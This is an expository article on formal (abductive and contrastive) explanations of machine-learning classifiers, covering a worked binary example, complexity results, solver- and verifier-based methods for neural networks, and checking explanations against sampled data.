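# Formal Explanations of Classifiers Checked Against the Model or Against Sampled Data

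## Classifiers, predictions and formal explanations

A formal explanation of a classifier's prediction is a set of input features that provably suffice for the prediction or that can provably overturn it if changed. When a bank's model refuses a loan, for example, the applicant may want to know which entries on the form were enough for the refusal, or which would have to change to reverse it. Many methods address such questions, but a formal explanation has an exact logical definition, so it is possible to check whether a given set of features meets it. The check can cover every possible input, which in practice requires reasoning about the model's internals, or only a finite set of inputs and their predictions, which does not. Research on formal explanations for machine-learning models dates from 2018 and is part of explainable AI (XAI), which tries to make models' outputs understandable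 to the people who rely on them.

### Features, inputs and the running example

A classifier assigns an input to one of a finite number of classes. The input consists of values for $m$ features, numbered $F = \{1, \ldots, m\}$; for a loan these might be income, age and existing debt. Each feature $i$ has a domain $D_i$, the set of values it can take, and the feature space $\mathbb{F} = D_1 \times \ldots \times D_m$ is the set of all possible inputs. A classifier is a function $\kappa$ from the feature space to the set of classes, however it is computed. Decision trees, random forests and neural networks all fit this definition, as Marques-Silva (2022) explains in the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*. An instance, written $(v, c)$, is the particular input $v$ someone wants explained together with its prediction $c = \kappa(v)$.

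The definitions below assume that the classifier is not constant, so at least two classes occur. They also treat the features as independent, so the feature space includes combinations that never occur in reality, such as a pregnant man. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) use this example in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* to argue for excluding impossible inputs.

Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martínez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, use an example small enough to check by hand. It has four features, each 0 or 1, so there are sixteen possible inputs. They also draw a sample of seven from these inputs. The classifier predicts 1 when $x_2 = 1$ and at least one of $x_1$ and $x_4$ is 1. It also predicts 1 on the input 1000 ($x_1 = 1$ and the rest 0). It predicts 0 on all other inputs.

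| Input ($x_1x_2x_3x_4$) | Prediction | Input ($x_1x_2x_3x_4$) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 1000 | 1 |
| 0001 | 0 | 1001 | 0 |
| 0010 | 0 | 1010 | 0 |
| 0011 | 0 | 1011 | 0 |
| 0100 | 0 | 1100 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1 | 1101 | 1 |
| 0110 | 0 | 1110 | 1 |
| 0111 | 1 | 1111 | 1 |

The instance is 1111, for which the prediction is 1.

### Why this prediction: abductive explanations

Suppose someone freezes the features in a set $X$ at the values they have in the instance and lets all the others vary freely. If the prediction never changes, $X$ is a weak abductive explanation, or WAXp:

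$$\mathrm{WAXp}(X) := \forall (x \in \mathbb{F}).\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \big(\kappa(x) = c\big)$$

In words, every input that agrees with the instance on $X$ receives the same prediction as the instance. A single counterexample, meaning an input that agrees on $X$ but receives a different prediction, refutes the claim.

In the example, freezing features 1 and 2 at the value 1 leaves four inputs: 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111. The table gives 1 for all four, so $\{1,2\}$ is a WAXp. Freezing feature 1 alone leaves eight inputs, including 1001, for which the table gives 0, so $\{1\}$ is not a WAXp.

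The set of all features always passes, because only the instance itself agrees with the instance on everything. As an explanation it is useless. An abductive explanation, or AXp, therefore has to be a WAXp from which no feature can go:

$$\mathrm{AXp}(X) := \mathrm{WAXp}(X) \wedge \forall (t \in X).\ \neg\mathrm{WAXp}(X \setminus \{t\})$$

Testing single removals is enough here. Adding a feature to a WAXp only shrinks the set of inputs to check, so every set containing a WAXp is also a WAXp. If any proper subset of $X$ were a WAXp, then $X$ minus some single feature would be one too.

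Six of the sixteen subsets of features are WAXps for the instance 1111: $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,4\}$ and the four larger sets that contain at least one of them. Only $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,4\}$ are AXps. Each gives a rule, such as "if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, the prediction is 1", and each fully explains why the model predicted 1. "Minimal" means only that no feature in the set is superfluous, so a prediction can have several AXps of different sizes.

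An AXp is also specific to its instance. The input 1000 receives the prediction 1 too, but changing any one of features 1, 3 and 4 flips the prediction, while changing feature 2 does not. The only AXp for this input is therefore $\{1,3,4\}$.

Formal explanations are useful even for a readable model such as a decision tree, because the path from the root to the leaf can include features that aren't needed to guarantee the prediction. Marques-Silva gives an example from a tree for tic-tac-toe positions. The path for his instance tests all five features, but two of them, at their values in the instance, guarantee the prediction whatever the other three are, so the path is a WAXp with three redundant features.

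*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which is about models that label the nodes of a graph, still defines an explanation by the same two conditions, sufficiency and minimality.

### Why not another prediction: contrastive explanations

The refused applicant may care less about what sufficed for the refusal than about what could reverse it. A weak contrastive explanation, or WCXp, is a set $Y$ of features that can change, all others staying fixed, so that the prediction changes:

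$$\mathrm{WCXp}(Y) := \exists (x \in \mathbb{F}).\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \big(\kappa(x) \neq c\big)$$

In words, some input differs from the instance only within $Y$ and receives another prediction. A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is again one from which no feature can go:

$$\mathrm{CXp}(Y) := \mathrm{WCXp}(Y) \wedge \forall (t \in Y).\ \neg\mathrm{WCXp}(Y \setminus \{t\})$$

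Flipping feature 2 of 1111 gives 1011, which the classifier assigns 0, so $\{2\}$ is a CXp. Flipping feature 1 alone gives 0111 and flipping feature 4 alone gives 1110, and the classifier still assigns 1 to both. Flipping the two together gives 0110, which it assigns 0, so $\{1,4\}$ is the only other CXp.

Because this formula uses the quantifier "there exists", it guarantees only that some change to these features overturns the prediction, not that every change does. If income is the only feature in a CXp for a refused loan, some other income would have led to a different decision, but we cannot tell which from the set of features alone. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) points out that CXps are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to change a model's output. A CXp is the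 same thing if the alteration is measured by which features changed rather than by how far they changed.

Feature 3 appears in no AXp and no CXp of the instance 1111. Such a feature is called irrelevant, and a feature that occurs in at least one AXp is called relevant. Irrelevance is also specific to an instance. The model depends on feature 3 elsewhere, since it assigns 1 to 1000 and 0 to 1010.

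### How the two kinds determine each other

A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one element with every set in the family. It is minimal if removing any element breaks this property. The CXps of the example are $\{2\}$ and $\{1,4\}$. A set that hits both must contain feature 2 and at least one of features 1 and 4, so the minimal hitting sets are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,4\}$, which are the AXps. Conversely, a set hits both AXps if it contains either feature 2 or both features 1 and 4, so the minimal hitting sets of the AXps are the CXps.

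This always works, and the reason is short. To deny that $X$ is a WAXp is to claim that some input agrees with the instance on $X$ and receives another prediction. That input differs from the instance only outside $X$, so

$$\mathrm{WAXp}(X) \iff \neg\,\mathrm{WCXp}(F \setminus X).$$

The set $F \setminus X$ is a WCXp exactly when it contains some CXp, because we can remove features from a WCXp until it is minimal. Hence fixing the features in $X$ guarantees the prediction, making $X$ a WAXp, exactly when $X$ hits every CXp, that is, shares at least one feature with each. The minimal sets of this kind are the AXps. Swapping the roles of the two predicates proves the other half.

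Marques-Silva traces the result to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems in the 1980s. It is useful in practice because a complete list of one kind of explanation yields the complete list of the other. The proof does not depend on $x$ ranging over the whole feature space, and Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martínez prove the same duality for explanations from a sample.

### The tools that came before

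The best-known explanation tools work differently. LIME queries the classifier on sampled variations of an input and fits the outputs with a simple model, such as a linear one, whose weights serve as the explanation. SHAP treats the features as players in a cooperative game and scores each by its average contribution to the model's expected output, called its Shapley value. SHAP approximates these values, and even exact Shapley values can give weight to irrelevant features. Anchors looks for a set of features that, when fixed at the instance's values, keeps the prediction the same with high probability, which it estimates from samples.

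None of these tools proves that its output suffices for the prediction. Marques-Silva mentions an explanation that was consistent with both an approved loan application and a declined one, which made it useless to either applicant. Two groups set out to provide a guarantee of sufficiency at about the same time. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports that one group defined minimal sufficient sets for classifiers built from Bayesian networks, calling them prime implicant explanations, and that the other independently arrived at the same idea for classifiers in general. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) presented the general version in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. They objected that heuristic methods gave no way to tell how far an explanation was from a minimal one. They translated the model into logical constraints and used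 an automated reasoner to decide whether a set of feature values entails the prediction.

The term "abductive explanation" comes from logic, where abduction is the search for hypotheses that, given a background theory, entail an observation. Here the feature values are the hypotheses, the encoded model is the theory, and the prediction is the observation.

### What the check covers and what it requires

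In all four formulas, $x$ ranges over the feature space. Létoffé and colleagues obtain a second version of each by replacing the feature space with a sample $S$, a finite set of $n$ inputs with their predictions. A sample-based WAXp is a set $X$ such that every input in $S$ that agrees with the instance on $X$ has the same prediction as the instance. The other definitions change in the same way. The inputs can come from queries to the model or from an existing dataset, including the training data. Cooper and Amgoud describe the result as an ordinary AXp under an artificial constraint that allows only the inputs in the sample.

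Létoffé and colleagues call explanations model-aware when they are over the whole feature space and obtained from a logical representation of the model, and model-agnostic when they are over a sample. Others use "model-agnostic" differently. In *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche (2023) calls a method model-based if it has enough information about the classifier to work out which inputs belong to which class, and model-agnostic if it can only query the classifier for the labels of inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues called their own method model-agnostic because it applies to any type of model that can be encoded in logic, although it needs the whole model in that form. In what follows, a model-agnostic explanation is always a sample-based one.

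The range of the quantifier and the access to the model usually go together, but not always. Someone who can only query the example classifier could submit all sixteen inputs, write down the table above and establish every AXp over the full feature space. Cooper and Amgoud note that exhaustive search is the only method for a black box, but it soon becomes impractical, since thirty binary features make more than a billion inputs and a hundred make about $10^{30}$. Conversely, an engineer who has every weight of a neural network can still check an explanation against a few thousand rows of data, perhaps because reasoning about the weights would take too long. Her knowledge of the weights then adds nothing to the result, because how much a successful check proves depends on the range of the quantifier, and access affects only how one can carry out the check.

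Access to the model is still a practical problem. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martínez mention that some models, such as kernel-based support vector machines, are awkward to encode in logic, and that some owners will not disclose a model because it encodes sensitive data. Checking explanations against sampled data avoids both difficulties.

### Polynomial time, NP and co-NP

The other reason for turning to samples is running time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of its input, and computer scientists generally consider a problem tractable if such an algorithm exists. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time, however long the proof takes to find. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be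 set to true and false so that the whole formula is true. A setting that works is the proof. A problem is in the class co-NP if every "no" has such a proof. If the classifier itself runs in polynomial time, WCXp is in NP, because one input with a different prediction proves the "yes". WAXp is in co-NP, because the same input is a counterexample and proves the "no". Confirming a WAXp means ruling out all counterexamples, and no short proof of this is known in general. The hardest problems in each class are called complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers expect that none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). Testing a WAXp is co-NP-complete for classifiers in general.

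Marques-Silva's survey shows how this hardness arises in an ordinary model, the random forest. The construction starts with a formula made of $n$ clauses, all of which must be true at once. Each clause has a small decision tree that predicts 1 when the clause is true and 0 otherwise, and another $n - 1$ trees always predict 0. The forest decides by majority vote, so it predicts 1 exactly when all $n$ clause trees do. Finding a counterexample to the claim that the forest always predicts 0 therefore means finding an input that satisfies the formula.

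### The argument for samples

Létoffé and colleagues turn to samples when the model is complex, and their reasoning comes down to three premises:

1. For complex models, nobody can decide the WAXp predicate over the feature space in polynomial time.
2. Over a sample, anyone can, whatever the model.
3. An explanation that is valid on a sample is still rigorous.

If all of this holds, samples give up nothing essential and make the problem tractable.

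The intractability claim concerns worst cases and assumes P ≠ NP. It also does not apply to every kind of model. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez, Mengel and colleagues, 2024) lists decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers among those for which finding an AXp is tractable. Marques-Silva warned in 2022 against treating hard problems as hopeless, since modern satisfiability solvers routinely solve formulas with millions of variables. Whether finding an AXp is feasible for the models people actually use is therefore partly an empirical question.

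Checking an explanation against a sample is fast because it requires going through $n$ rows and comparing at most $m$ values in each. But the time is polynomial in the size of the sample, which can be as large as the feature space. With $m$ binary features, the complete table has $2^m$ rows, and checking against it is exhaustive search. A smaller sample saves time because the check skips the inputs that the sample leaves out.

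Whether sample-based explanations are rigorous depends on what "rigorous" means. Cooper and Amgoud, who introduced sample-based AXps, call them approximations and concede that they hold only for the inputs in the dataset. In his 2022 survey, Marques-Silva wrote that model-agnostic approaches offer no guarantees of rigour, referring to tools like LIME, SHAP and Anchors. Four years later, he and his co-authors describe sample-based explanations, which are also model-agnostic, as a rigorous alternative to Anchors. The two statements are compatible if rigour means an exact proof of a claim about the sample. But the loan applicant asked about the model, and a proof about the sample answers her question only to the extent that the missing inputs would not have changed the result.

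## Checking an explanation against the model itself

Exhaustive search is feasible only for the smallest feature spaces. Model-aware explainers therefore describe the model in logic or arithmetic and use an automated reasoner, called a solver, to search for a counterexample.

### Turning the check into a search

A set $X$ is a WAXp exactly when this formula has no solution:

$$\Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \big(\kappa(x) \neq c\big)$$

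The first part of the formula fixes the features in $X$ at the instance's values, and the second part requires a different prediction. The explainer encodes the classifier $\kappa$ as constraints, adds both parts and passes everything to the solver. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample, which shows that $X$ is not a WAXp. If the solver proves that no solution exists, $X$ is a WAXp.

The classifier in the running example predicts 1 exactly when this formula is true:

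$$\big(x_2 \wedge (x_1 \vee x_4)\big) \vee \big(x_1 \wedge \neg x_2 \wedge \neg x_3 \wedge \neg x_4\big)$$

To test $\{1,2\}$ for the instance 1111, the explainer sets $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 1 and uses the solver to search for values of $x_3$ and $x_4$ that make the formula false. None exist, because the first bracket is true whatever $x_3$ and $x_4$ are, and the solver can establish this without trying the four remaining inputs. To test $\{1\}$, the explainer sets only $x_1$ to 1, and the solver can return 1001 as a counterexample.

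The right solver depends on the model. A satisfiability solver works with true-or-false variables, which is enough for decision trees and for random forests that decide by majority vote. Neural networks calculate with real numbers, so Ignatiev and colleagues encoded them for mixed integer linear programming (MILP), which solves linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. A common network unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if this is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces, and a binary variable can select between them.

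Marques-Silva works through a network with one such unit and two binary inputs. It predicts 1 when $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ is positive. The encoding of the unit is

$$x_1 + x_2 - 0.5 = t - s, \quad t, s \geq 0, \quad z = 1 \rightarrow t \leq 0, \quad z = 0 \rightarrow s \leq 0.$$

Here $t$ is the unit's output, $s$ is the amount by which the sum falls below zero, and the binary variable $z$ forces $t$ or $s$ to be 0. For the instance $(1, 0)$ the sum is 0.5, so the prediction is 1. If the explainer fixes $x_1 = 1$, the output is 0.5 or 1.5 depending on $x_2$, so no counterexample exists. If it fixes only $x_2 = 0$, the solver can set $x_1 = 0$, which makes the output 0 and changes the prediction. The AXp is therefore $\{1\}$. A real network needs a copy of these constraints for every unit, and each additional binary variable can double the number of cases.

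### From a sufficient set to an AXp

Passing the check makes a set a WAXp, but it may still contain superfluous features. The deletion algorithm removes them. It starts with all features fixed and goes through them one at a time, asking the solver whether a counterexample appears when this feature is free as well. If none appears, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again. For the instance 1111 and the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the run looks like this:

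| Feature to remove | Features still fixed | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | none | remove 1 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 0011 | keep 2 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | none | remove 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0110 | keep 4 |

The result is $\{2,4\}$. One pass is enough, with one test for each of the $m$ features, because a counterexample that appears when a feature becomes free remains a counterexample when more features become free. The order in which features are tested determines which AXp the algorithm finds, and the reverse order gives $\{1,2\}$. The algorithm can also start from a smaller set if that set is already a WAXp, so a user could check the output of a heuristic tool and, if it passes, shorten it to an AXp. The same loop produces a CXp if it tests for a WCXp instead of a WAXp.

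An AXp need not be the shortest one, and finding the shortest takes more work. Ignatiev and colleagues' second algorithm uses counterexamples to find it. Every counterexample differs from the instance on some set of features, and a WAXp must fix at least one of them. The algorithm collects these sets, computes a smallest set that contains at least one feature from each, and tests it. In the running example, it might begin with the empty set and get the counterexample 0000, which differs from 1111 on every feature. It then tries $\{1\}$ and gets 1001, which differs on features 2 and 3. It tries $\{2\}$ and gets 0110, which differs on features 1 and 4. No single feature is in all three sets, so the next candidate has two features, for example $\{1,2\}$, which passes. In the worst case, the number of rounds is exponential in the number of features, so most explainers instead return a set from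 which no feature can be removed.

### Why the check is hard in the worst case

The deletion algorithm needs few tests, so the difficulty must lie in each test. Deciding whether a logical formula $\varphi$ is true under every setting of its variables is known to be co-NP-complete. We can translate this problem into testing a WAXp, which shows that testing a WAXp is among the hardest problems in co-NP.

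The translation uses a classifier with one binary feature for each variable of $\varphi$ and one extra binary feature $y$. It predicts 1 when $\varphi$ is true and $y = 1$, and 0 otherwise. The definitions exclude constant classifiers, and $y$ keeps this one from being constant when $\varphi$ is always true. We then pick any setting $v$ of the variables. If $\varphi$ is false under $v$, the formula is not always true and we are done. If $\varphi$ is true under $v$, the classifier predicts 1 for the instance consisting of $v$ and $y = 1$. With $y$ fixed at 1, the prediction depends only on $\varphi$, so $\{y\}$ is a WAXp exactly when $\varphi$ is always true. A polynomial-time test for WAXps would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in co-NP.

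This argument covers classifiers that can express any formula. Extending it to a particular type of model requires building the formulas into models of that type. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) does this for ensembles, which combine the votes of several simpler models. It uses formulas that join terms by "or", where each term joins conditions by "and". Deciding whether such a formula is always true is already co-NP-complete. For random forests, the construction mirrors the earlier one with clauses. Each of the $k$ terms has its own small tree, but here the $k - 1$ extra trees always predict 1, so one true term is enough for a majority.

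The same paper shows that checking a WAXp takes polynomial time for a single decision tree or linear model but is co-NP-complete for ensembles of either, even if each model in the ensemble has constant size. For trees, reducing the number of models makes checking easier. Every input ends in one leaf of each tree, so $k$ trees with at most $s$ leaves each allow at most $s^k$ combinations of leaves, and an explainer can go through all of them if $k$ is small. Three trees with 100 leaves each allow up to a million combinations, while a hundred such trees allow up to $10^{200}$.

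The check is already intractable for an ensemble of two linear models. A linear model compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. If both models must vote for a different prediction to change the result, their two thresholds can restrict a weighted sum to a single value, which a counterexample must match exactly. Finding a counterexample can then require deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total, which is an NP-complete problem.

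### Models with fast checks

A decision tree gives an input a different prediction only if the input meets every condition on a path to a leaf with that prediction. The explainer therefore lists the paths to other predictions and notes, for each path, which features of the instance violate a condition. Fixing any one of these features at its value in the instance blocks the path.

A tree for the running example can test $x_2$ first and $x_1$ second. If $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 = 0$, it goes on to $x_4$. If $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$, it goes on to $x_3$ and, where necessary, $x_4$. Four paths lead to the prediction 0:

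| Path to prediction 0 | Features on which 1111 violates it |
|---|---|
| $x_2 = 0$, $x_1 = 0$ | 1, 2 |
| $x_2 = 0$, $x_1 = 1$, $x_3 = 1$ | 2 |
| $x_2 = 0$, $x_1 = 1$, $x_3 = 0$, $x_4 = 1$ | 2, 3 |
| $x_2 = 1$, $x_1 = 0$, $x_4 = 0$ | 1, 4 |

A WAXp must contain at least one feature from every row. It must contain feature 2 because the second row has no other feature, and feature 2 also appears in the first and third rows. It must also contain 1 or 4 from the last row, so the AXps are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. The CXps are the rows that contain no other row, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,4\}$. Since there are no more rows than leaves, the explainer can list all CXps and find one AXp in polynomial time. Finding a smallest AXp is NP-complete even for a single tree, according to Bassan and colleagues.

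A monotonic classifier's prediction never falls when a feature's value rises. Checking an explanation of such a model takes two predictions. The explainer sets all free features to their lowest values, then to their highest, and compares the results. If they agree, every input in between receives the same prediction. Marques-Silva's example is a classifier that turns four scores from 0 to 10 into a letter grade. The instance has scores of 10, 10, 5 and 0 and receives an A. Lowering the first score to 0 gives a C and lowering the second to 0 gives an E, so both must stay fixed. The other two can take any value without changing the grade. This check needs no encoding and no access to the model's internals, but it does require a guarantee that the model is monotonic.

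Checking an explanation of a linear model is just as easy. The explainer sets each free feature to the value that pushes the weighted sum furthest towards the other class, then compares the sum with the threshold to see whether the class changes. For linear models and naive Bayes classifiers, even finding a smallest AXp takes only polynomial time. Other tractable families include decision diagrams and certain restricted logical languages.

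### What solvers manage in practice

Létoffé and colleagues' first premise in arguing for samples is that nobody can decide the WAXp predicate in polynomial time for complex models. This is correct for forests and neural networks in the worst case, but a forest trained on data need not resemble one built to encode a difficult formula. When a modern satisfiability solver reaches a contradiction, it derives a constraint that rules out other attempts that would fail for the same reason, which often lets it avoid most of the search.

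In 2022 Marques-Silva reported that solvers could compute AXps and CXps for random forests with thousands of nodes, which he considered representative of forests in practical use. One study he cites found this faster than computing heuristic explanations. He drew a similar conclusion about boosted trees, in which each tree contributes a number and the sign of the total determines which of two classes is predicted (*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, 2026). For ensembles of these sizes, worst-case hardness is a poor reason to give up checking explanations over the full feature space.

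At the time of the same survey, explainers that covered the whole feature space could handle neural networks with only a few tens of neurons. Image-recognition networks have thousands of times as many, so most later work on larger networks addresses a different question.

### Restricting the check to nearby inputs

A distance-restricted explanation considers only inputs close to the instance. With $\varepsilon$ as the greatest distance allowed, the weak version of the definition becomes

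$$\forall (x \in \mathbb{F}).\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i) \wedge \lVert x - v \rVert \leq \varepsilon\Big] \rightarrow \big(\kappa(x) = c\big).$$

For images, the distance is usually the largest change in any single feature. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, all the free pixels can change at once, each becoming lighter or darker by up to 0.05.

With binary features, it makes more sense to measure distance by the number of features that change. If at most one feature of 1111 can change, the only counterexample is 1011, so $\{2\}$ is a distance-restricted AXp. If up to two can change, 0110 is a counterexample to $\{2\}$, and the AXps are again $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. A WAXp over the whole feature space is valid at every distance, but a set that is valid at one distance can fail at a greater one.

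The restriction helps because it turns the check into a test of local robustness, which researchers had already studied intensively. A network is locally robust at an input if no other input within distance $\varepsilon$ receives a different prediction, which is true exactly when the empty set is a distance-restricted WAXp. To test a larger set $X$, an explainer runs the same robustness check but allows only the features outside $X$ to vary. Any robustness verifier can therefore serve as the solver, and an explainer can handle roughly the same networks as its verifier. An explanation takes longer than a single robustness check, however, because an image has hundreds or thousands of features and each may require its own test.

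Verifiers also work better on a small region. Many compute linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output that hold throughout the region. If the bounds show that the predicted class always has the highest score, no counterexample exists. The bounds are quick to compute but become looser as the region grows, until they prove nothing. A verifier can then use branch and bound, which splits the problem into two cases, one where a certain ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative, and computes tighter bounds for each. If the splitting continues long enough, it always reaches an answer, but the number of subproblems can grow exponentially, so users set a time limit.

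If time runs out before the explainer determines whether a feature is necessary, the safe choice is to keep that feature fixed. The result is still a WAXp, because the explainer freed only features it had proved unnecessary, but it may not be an AXp.

The user gives up coverage. Suppose a distance-restricted explanation for a refused loan consists of income and existing debt. It guarantees the refusal as long as the other entries change only a little, so it may not cover an applicant twenty years older. But the check covers every input within the distance, even if there are infinitely many, and the user knows exactly where the guarantee ends.

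### Verified explanations for larger networks

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested this approach on four networks. The smallest has 20 ReLUs, and the largest, a seven-layer convolutional network, has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. Their explainer, FaVeX, tries to free features in batches before falling back on single ones. It also reuses the splits from one branch-and-bound run in the next, since consecutive questions differ by only a few features.

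The standard method was tested on a three-layer network with about 25,000 ReLUs that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and a limit of 60 seconds per question to the verifier, computing an explanation took about 45 minutes per image, and the average explanation contained 248 pixels. The verifier found no counterexample for any of these pixels, and each was kept only because time ran out. The explanations were therefore sufficient, but there was no evidence that they were minimal.

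De Palma and colleagues therefore label a feature "unknown" when the verifier runs out of time on it, and let it vary in all later tests. This enlarges the region that the verifier searches and makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same images, the time fell to about ten minutes. The average explanation had 255 pixels, of which 160 came with a counterexample and 94 were unknown. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the time fell from two and a half hours to 19 minutes. The final set is still sufficient within the distance. But a counterexample for one pixel may also change the unknown pixels, so it does not prove that the pixel is necessary when those are fixed. In an example with nine features, the new procedure finds a counterexample for a feature that the standard procedure proves unnecessary.

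The standard method took more than seven hours per CIFAR-10 image on the seven-layer network. The averages for this network come from only three images, and those for the three-layer network from ten. De Palma and colleagues trained the three-layer network to be verifiably robust and took the seven-layer one from earlier work that also aimed for verifiable robustness. Such training makes verification easier, so networks of the same size with ordinary training may well be harder to explain.

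*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) relies mostly on bounds that are quick to compute, using them to free many features in one step. Features that each pass a test alone cannot always be freed together. In the running example, features 1 and 4 both pass alone, but freeing them together allows the counterexample 0110. FAME therefore adds up the features' effects. For each other class, the linear bounds give a baseline for its score minus the predicted class's score, and the most that each free feature could add to that difference. If the baseline is −5 and three features can add at most 2, 2 and 3.5, FAME can free the first two together, because the total is −1, but not all three, because the total would be 2.5. After each round, it recomputes the bounds for a smaller region, where they are tighter, and tries to free more features.

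Boumazouza and colleagues compared their explainer with VeriX+, an earlier one that uses an exact verifier. They ran both on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. They averaged only over images for which the prediction was not robust, because the explanation for a robust prediction is empty.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
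|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, and 25 times faster on the last. The paper describes FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but on the fully connected GTSRB network they were larger. FAME's sets are minimal only relative to the bounds, which means that no other feature can be freed using the bounds alone. A final run of VeriX+ uses an exact verifier to find any features that can still be freed. Two AXps for the same prediction can differ in size, so FAME can produce a smaller set than VeriX+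 alone, and sometimes does.

Boumazouza and colleagues also report explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, trained on CIFAR-10. They believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a simplified, abstract version of the network and refines it step by step, producing smaller and smaller sufficient sets until one is minimal.

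For neural networks, the premise is partly right. Explainers can now prove that an explanation is sufficient near an instance for networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, far more than they could handle in 2022. They cannot yet do this quickly, and for the largest of these networks they cannot show that the explanations are minimal. The original definition of a WAXp also requires sufficiency over the whole feature space, which these results do not establish.

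### Access, encoding and length

All these methods need the complete model, except in special cases like monotonic classifiers. A bank can run them on its own system, but an applicant or an outside auditor can run them only if the bank shares every weight.

The proof is also about the encoding, so it applies to the deployed model only if the encoding and the model compute the same function. For random forests, the two can differ in their voting rule. The satisfiability encodings that Marques-Silva describes assume that each tree casts one vote, but some software averages the trees' probabilities instead. If three trees give class 1 the probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the majority votes for class 0, while the average of about 0.57 favours class 1. An explainer that encodes the wrong rule may prove a claim that is false for the deployed model.

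Arithmetic precision can cause the same problem in a neural network. The MILP encoding treats weights and inputs as real numbers, whereas a computer rounds after almost every operation. For example, a unit might be active when $x_1 + x_2 - 0.3$ is greater than 0. For the inputs 0.1 and 0.2, the exact result is 0, so the unit is inactive. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly above 0.3, so the unit is active. Such differences matter only when two classes have almost the same score, but a solver has to rule out counterexamples in those cases too. One remedy is to require that the predicted class's score exceed every other class's score by more than the largest possible rounding error. If engineers compress the network to lower precision before deployment, they should encode the compressed version.

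A provably correct explanation may still be too long to be useful to a person. In the experiments above, the explanations contained between 114 and 462 features on average. De Palma and colleagues show an MNIST digit for which the standard explanation covers so much of the image that they consider it uninformative. Better solvers can remove features that were kept only because time ran out, but they cannot shorten an explanation whose features are all necessary. A single unusual combination of values among the free features is enough to make another feature necessary. Restricting the distance makes such combinations rarer, and probabilistic explanations allow a small share of them.

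## Checking an explanation against a sample

Checking an explanation against a sample requires no encoding or solver, because a program can read the sample row by row. Cooper and Amgoud proposed this in 2023 for black boxes and for neural networks that are impractical to write as a formula.

### Reading the rows

In the sample-based definitions, $x$ ranges over the $n$ rows of the sample $S$ instead of the feature space:

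$$\mathrm{WAXp}_S(X) := \forall (x \in S).\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \big(\kappa(x) = c\big)$$

$$\mathrm{WCXp}_S(Y) := \exists (x \in S).\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \big(\kappa(x) \neq c\big)$$

Cooper and Amgoud defined only the abductive version. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martínez added the contrastive one two years later in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*.

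To test whether $X$ is a WAXp on the sample, a program compares each row with the instance on the features in $X$. If a row matches on all of them but has a different prediction, it is a counterexample and the test ends. If the program finds no counterexample in any row, $X$ passes. The program makes at most $m$ comparisons in each of $n$ rows, so its running time grows at most in proportion to $m \times n$, written $O(mn)$. For 250 features and a million rows, the test needs at most 250 million comparisons, which take an ordinary computer about a second.

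The procedure uses no information about the classifier except the column of predictions, so a row takes equally long to check whether its prediction came from a tree with three leaves or a network with billions of weights. Cooper and Amgoud count this among the main advantages of samples, since the test takes time linear in the sample size for any classifier. If the predictions haven't already been recorded, obtaining them takes $n$ queries, which for a large model can take much longer than the check.

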